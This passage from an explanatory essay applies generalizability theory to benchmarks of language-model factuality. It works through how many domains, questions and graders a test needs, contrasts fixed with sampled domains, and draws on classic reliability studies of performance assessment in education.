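It runs from 0 to 1. The next table applies both formulas to three tests. The last column shows the smallest difference between two models' scores that is unlikely to be due to chance, calculated as 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

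| Test | Error from interaction | Error from questions | Coefficient | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 domains of 200 questions | 7.2 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 8.4 points |
| 50 domains of 20 questions | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 4.6 points |
| 5 domains of 2,000 questions | 7.2 | 0.2 | 0.93 | 7.5 points |

Writing 9,000 more questions for the same five domains hardly helps, because the error from the interaction depends only on the number of domains. Even with unlimited questions, the coefficient would stay at 0.93.

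### The number of domains an evaluator needs

The answer depends on how much the models differ overall. If the test has so many questions that question-level error is negligible, reaching a coefficient of G takes

number of domains = (interaction variance / variance between models) × G / (1 − G)

Xie and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.916 between MMLU subjects, which implies that the interaction variance is about 9% of the variance between models. The table compares this with the worked example and with an invented group of leading models whose overall error rates have a standard deviation of only 3 points.

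| Models | Interaction variance relative to variance between models | Domains for 0.90 | Domains for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models on MMLU | 0.09 | 1 | 2 |
| Worked example | 0.36 | 4 | 7 |
| Leading models (invented) | 4 | 36 | 76 |

One or two domains can therefore be enough to separate strong models from weak ones, provided the domains are typical, which college mathematics is not. Choosing among the best few models may require dozens of domains.

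Estimating a model's error rate takes even more domains than comparing it with other models, because the sampled domains may happen to be easy. If the error rate varies across domains with a standard deviation of 15 points, this variation alone gives the overall error rate a standard error of 6.7 points with five domains and 2.1 with fifty.

According to the formula, the best test would put every question in a domain of its own. In practice, each new domain requires its own sources and experts. If setting up a domain costs as much as writing c questions, the best number of questions per domain is

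√(c × question-level variance / interaction variance)

If setting up a domain costs as much as 20 questions, this comes to 33 questions per domain. A budget worth 1,000 questions then covers about 19 domains and gives a coefficient of 0.95, compared with 0.91 if the same budget is spent on five domains. Thirty-three questions are too few to report a separate error rate for each domain, so an evaluator who needs those rates has to cover fewer domains or pay for more questions.

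### Fixed or sampled domains

These calculations hold only if the tested domains are a sample from a larger set. If a company will use a model for only five kinds of work and the evaluator tests all five, the company wants the score to include a model's unusual strength in any one of them. The interaction between model and domain is then part of what the evaluator is trying to measure, and only the question-level variance counts as error.

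When the domains are fixed, the advice about spreading questions reverses. With five fixed domains of 200 questions each, the variance the company cares about is 100 + 36/5, or 107.2, and the coefficient is 107.2 / (107.2 + 2), or 0.98. With 2,000 questions per domain, the coefficient rises to 0.998. More questions per domain now help, and adding a sixth domain would only make the score less relevant.

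In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) makes the same point about language models as graders. In his simulated data, treating the three grading models as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure applies only to those three models. Researchers who leave out an interaction therefore overstate how widely their results apply. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) cites an analysis in which leaving out an interaction with the test's items overstated reliability by a median of 0.04 and a mean of 0.09.

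How an analysis treats subjects can change a published ranking. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed 15 models' answers to 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with 100 wordings of the prompt. The models were clearly distinguishable when they treated every answer as a separate observation, but when they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger set, the possible ranks overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth from the top. The wording of the prompt mattered much less than the subject.

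Only part of the extra uncertainty comes from the subjects. The first analysis also made the ranking look too precise by counting each question 100 times, once per wording, as if the answers were independent. Still, a reader who wants to know how the models would do on subjects outside MMLU should use the ranking with the overlaps.

### The classic finding in education

In the early 1990s, several US states were trying out practical tasks to supplement or replace multiple-choice tests. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) found that the choice of tasks was a bigger problem than disagreement between raters, which many people had worried about. Trained raters agreed well. In one study, pupils tested which paper towel absorbed the most water and which surroundings sow bugs preferred. Some pupils did well on the towels and badly on the bugs, and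 others did the reverse.

This interaction between person and task accounted for 82% of the variance in that study, 49% in a mathematics study and 48% in a Californian science assessment. To reach a coefficient of 0.80, testers would have needed 23, 15 and 8 tasks, respectively. Among navy machinists and marines doing parts of their jobs, the interaction accounted for 60% and 55% of the variance, and testers would have needed 17 and 35 tasks to reach the same coefficient.

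Defenders of practical tests objected that the tasks weren't similar enough. Shavelson and colleagues replied that more similar tasks might represent the subject less well, and that pupils' results varied even across six versions of one electrical puzzle. A factuality evaluator could likewise get a high coefficient by choosing six closely related domains, but the score would represent a narrower range of knowledge.

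*Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* reanalyzes the data and attributes the variation both to the tasks themselves and to changes in a pupil's performance on the same task from one occasion to another. Most pupils had done each task only once, so a bad result could reflect a bad day. Models' answers also vary from one try to the next, which is another reason to ask some questions more than once.

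*What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026) reports a similar result for students' critical reasoning about online information. Two of its measures would reach a coefficient of 0.70 with four tasks per student, but a third would need about 22. The number of tasks limited reliability more than the number of raters did.

The percentages from education don't apply directly to domains, because a school task is often closer to a single question than to a whole domain. Unlike a pupil, a model can also answer thousands of questions, so evaluators can average away most of the question-level variance. The model-by-domain interaction remains, and evaluators have to estimate its size from data on models.

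### How large is the interaction in factuality tests?

There appears to be no published estimate of the model-by-domain interaction variance for a test made up only of factual questions. Naser gives separate figures for the effects of model and domain on invented references, but not for their interaction. Xu and colleagues found that in hardware architecture, 8.6% of the references from DeepSeek's model were invalid, as were 99.2% of those from Grok 4. This gap combines the overall difference between the models with the interaction, and Xu and colleagues don't separate the two.

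The closest estimate comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested models on TruthfulQA and three other safety benchmarks, which measured social bias, excessive refusals and sycophancy. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the random variance. The coefficient for an overall safety score was 0.25, so the error variance was three times the variance between models. Gringras projects that tripling the number of benchmarks and doubling the number of ways of running the models would raise the coefficient to only 0.51.

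However, this estimate is based on five models, and its confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the coefficient to 0.58. Sycophancy and bias have less in common than health and law do, so the interaction is probably smaller in a factuality evaluation.

Results from the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam suggest a small interaction between model and domain. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) reports that domain labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns in models' answers. Once the analysis removed general ability, answers to questions in the same domain were hardly more alike than answers across domains. But with so few models, the analysis could have missed weaker differences between domains, and the exam's difficulty filtering may have hidden others.

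Fan and colleagues' results allow a crude calculation of the interaction variance for law, medicine and research, the three domains where they checked citations. For the four models without web search in the earlier table of their results, it is about 39 squared points, close to the 36 in the worked example. Without GPT-5-nano, it falls to about 1. That model was wrong so often in medicine and research that its error rates there had little room to rise. Including the two models with web search raises the variance to about 110. All three figures include some chance variation.

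The estimate depends so heavily on the choice of models that evaluators should calculate it for the models they want to compare, leaving out near-copies. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applies generalizability theory to more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and warns that many are variants of a few base models, which makes results look more precise than they are. Its analysis groups models by features such as architecture and contributor, so it doesn't provide the missing estimate either.

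### Sampling domains at random

An evaluator needs a complete list of domains to draw from them at random, but no undisputed list of all human knowledge exists. Library classifications are probably the nearest thing. An evaluator could draw headings from one, selecting each with probability proportional to its weight. The sample would still reflect how librarians divided knowledge. Some headings would also contain few checkable facts, so the evaluator should record how many they skip.

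The problem is easier for a narrower body of knowledge. For their mathematics study, Shavelson and colleagues started with the goals of California's curriculum, linked them to activities that teachers commonly used, and turned a sample of the activities into test tasks. An evaluator of medical knowledge could draw topics from a medical classification in the same way.

Sampling from a complete list of domains also reduces the error. If the target knowledge consists of exactly 60 equally weighted domains and the evaluator tests 50 at random, only the ten untested domains create uncertainty about the interaction. The interaction then contributes a sixth as much to the error variance as it would if the 50 were drawn from an unlimited set. Testing all 60 removes this contribution, as in the case of fixed domains.

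Evaluators can also draw real user questions at random without choosing domains first. A sample of a thousand questions would cover many domains, roughly in proportion to how often people ask about them. But the evaluator would need experts in all those fields to check the answers, and rare subjects would get few questions or none.

Most evaluators choose their domains deliberately, as Jackson and colleagues did when they picked six professional fields for AA-Omniscience. The formula can't correct for such a choice. If models make more mistakes about everyday local facts than about professional ones, adding more professions would make the score look more reliable without revealing that difference.

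### Holding out whole domains

An evaluator who can't sample domains at random can at least check how well the results predict error rates in a new domain. They leave out each domain in turn, predict the models' error rates there from the other domains, as in the earlier tax example, and compare the predictions with the measured rates. The typical gap between the two shows how far off a prediction might be for an untested domain of a similar kind.

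An evaluator testing whether scores in some domains predict scores in others should leave out related domains together. Predicting a model's cardiology score from its scores in the rest of medicine is much easier than predicting its scores in all of medicine from those in law and history, and only the second prediction shows what to expect in an unfamiliar field. An evaluator can also keep a few domains secret and replace them from time to time. Keeping only the questions secret isn't enough, because a developer who knows the domains can still train a model on them.

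Adding domains makes the average more precise but does little to improve the prediction for any one new domain. In the worked example, even with unlimited questions, the difference between a model's relative position in a new domain and its average over the tested ones has a standard deviation of 6.6 points with five domains (√(36 × (1 + 1/5))) and 6.1 points with fifty. Someone who needs a model for tax law should therefore test it on tax law, even if a benchmark covers many other domains.

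Held-out domains also come from the evaluator's list, so they share its gaps. If every domain on the list depends on Wikipedia, accurately predicting results in one domain from results in another provides no evidence about subjects that Wikipedia covers badly.

### Limits set by the grader

More questions can't remove errors that come from the grader. For Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, nine language models gave 350,000 scores to chatbot answers, on a scale from 0 to 5. Some graders favoured some chatbots. The resulting error shrinks as the number of graders grows, but not as the number of questions does. With a single grader, the coefficient can never exceed

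variance between chatbots / (variance between chatbots + chatbot-by-grader variance)

On MT-Bench, a popular chatbot test, this limit was 0.60. Three of the nine graders were included only for experiments, among them a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With just the six current graders, the limit rose to 0.80, compared with 0.83 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.92 on Arena-Hard, two other public tests. Anand also found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, all too small for a single grader to detect reliably.

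Better instructions helped more than extra questions. When Anand replaced a general scoring guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the number of graders needed for a coefficient of 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. Asking graders to pick the better of two answers raised the coefficient's limit for one grader to 0.99, although this experiment covered only 11 chatbots. This method also introduced a new bias, because a chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

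If the model-by-grader variance in the worked example is 10 squared points, the coefficient for fifty domains of 20 questions falls from 0.97 to 0.89 with one grader. This drop is larger than the gain in reliability from the extra domains. Five graders would raise the coefficient to 0.95.

Short factual answers largely avoid this problem, because the grader only has to compare them with a reference answer. The limit matters more when graders score long answers or judge how harmful a mistake is.

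Adding graders doesn't correct mistakes that all of them make. Kishore simulated data in which AI graders rewarded long answers more than human graders did. Despite this bias, the AI graders had a high coefficient and agreed well with the humans. In a factuality evaluation, graders that share a misconception about medicine would likewise agree with one another, so experts in each domain need to check a sample of the grades.
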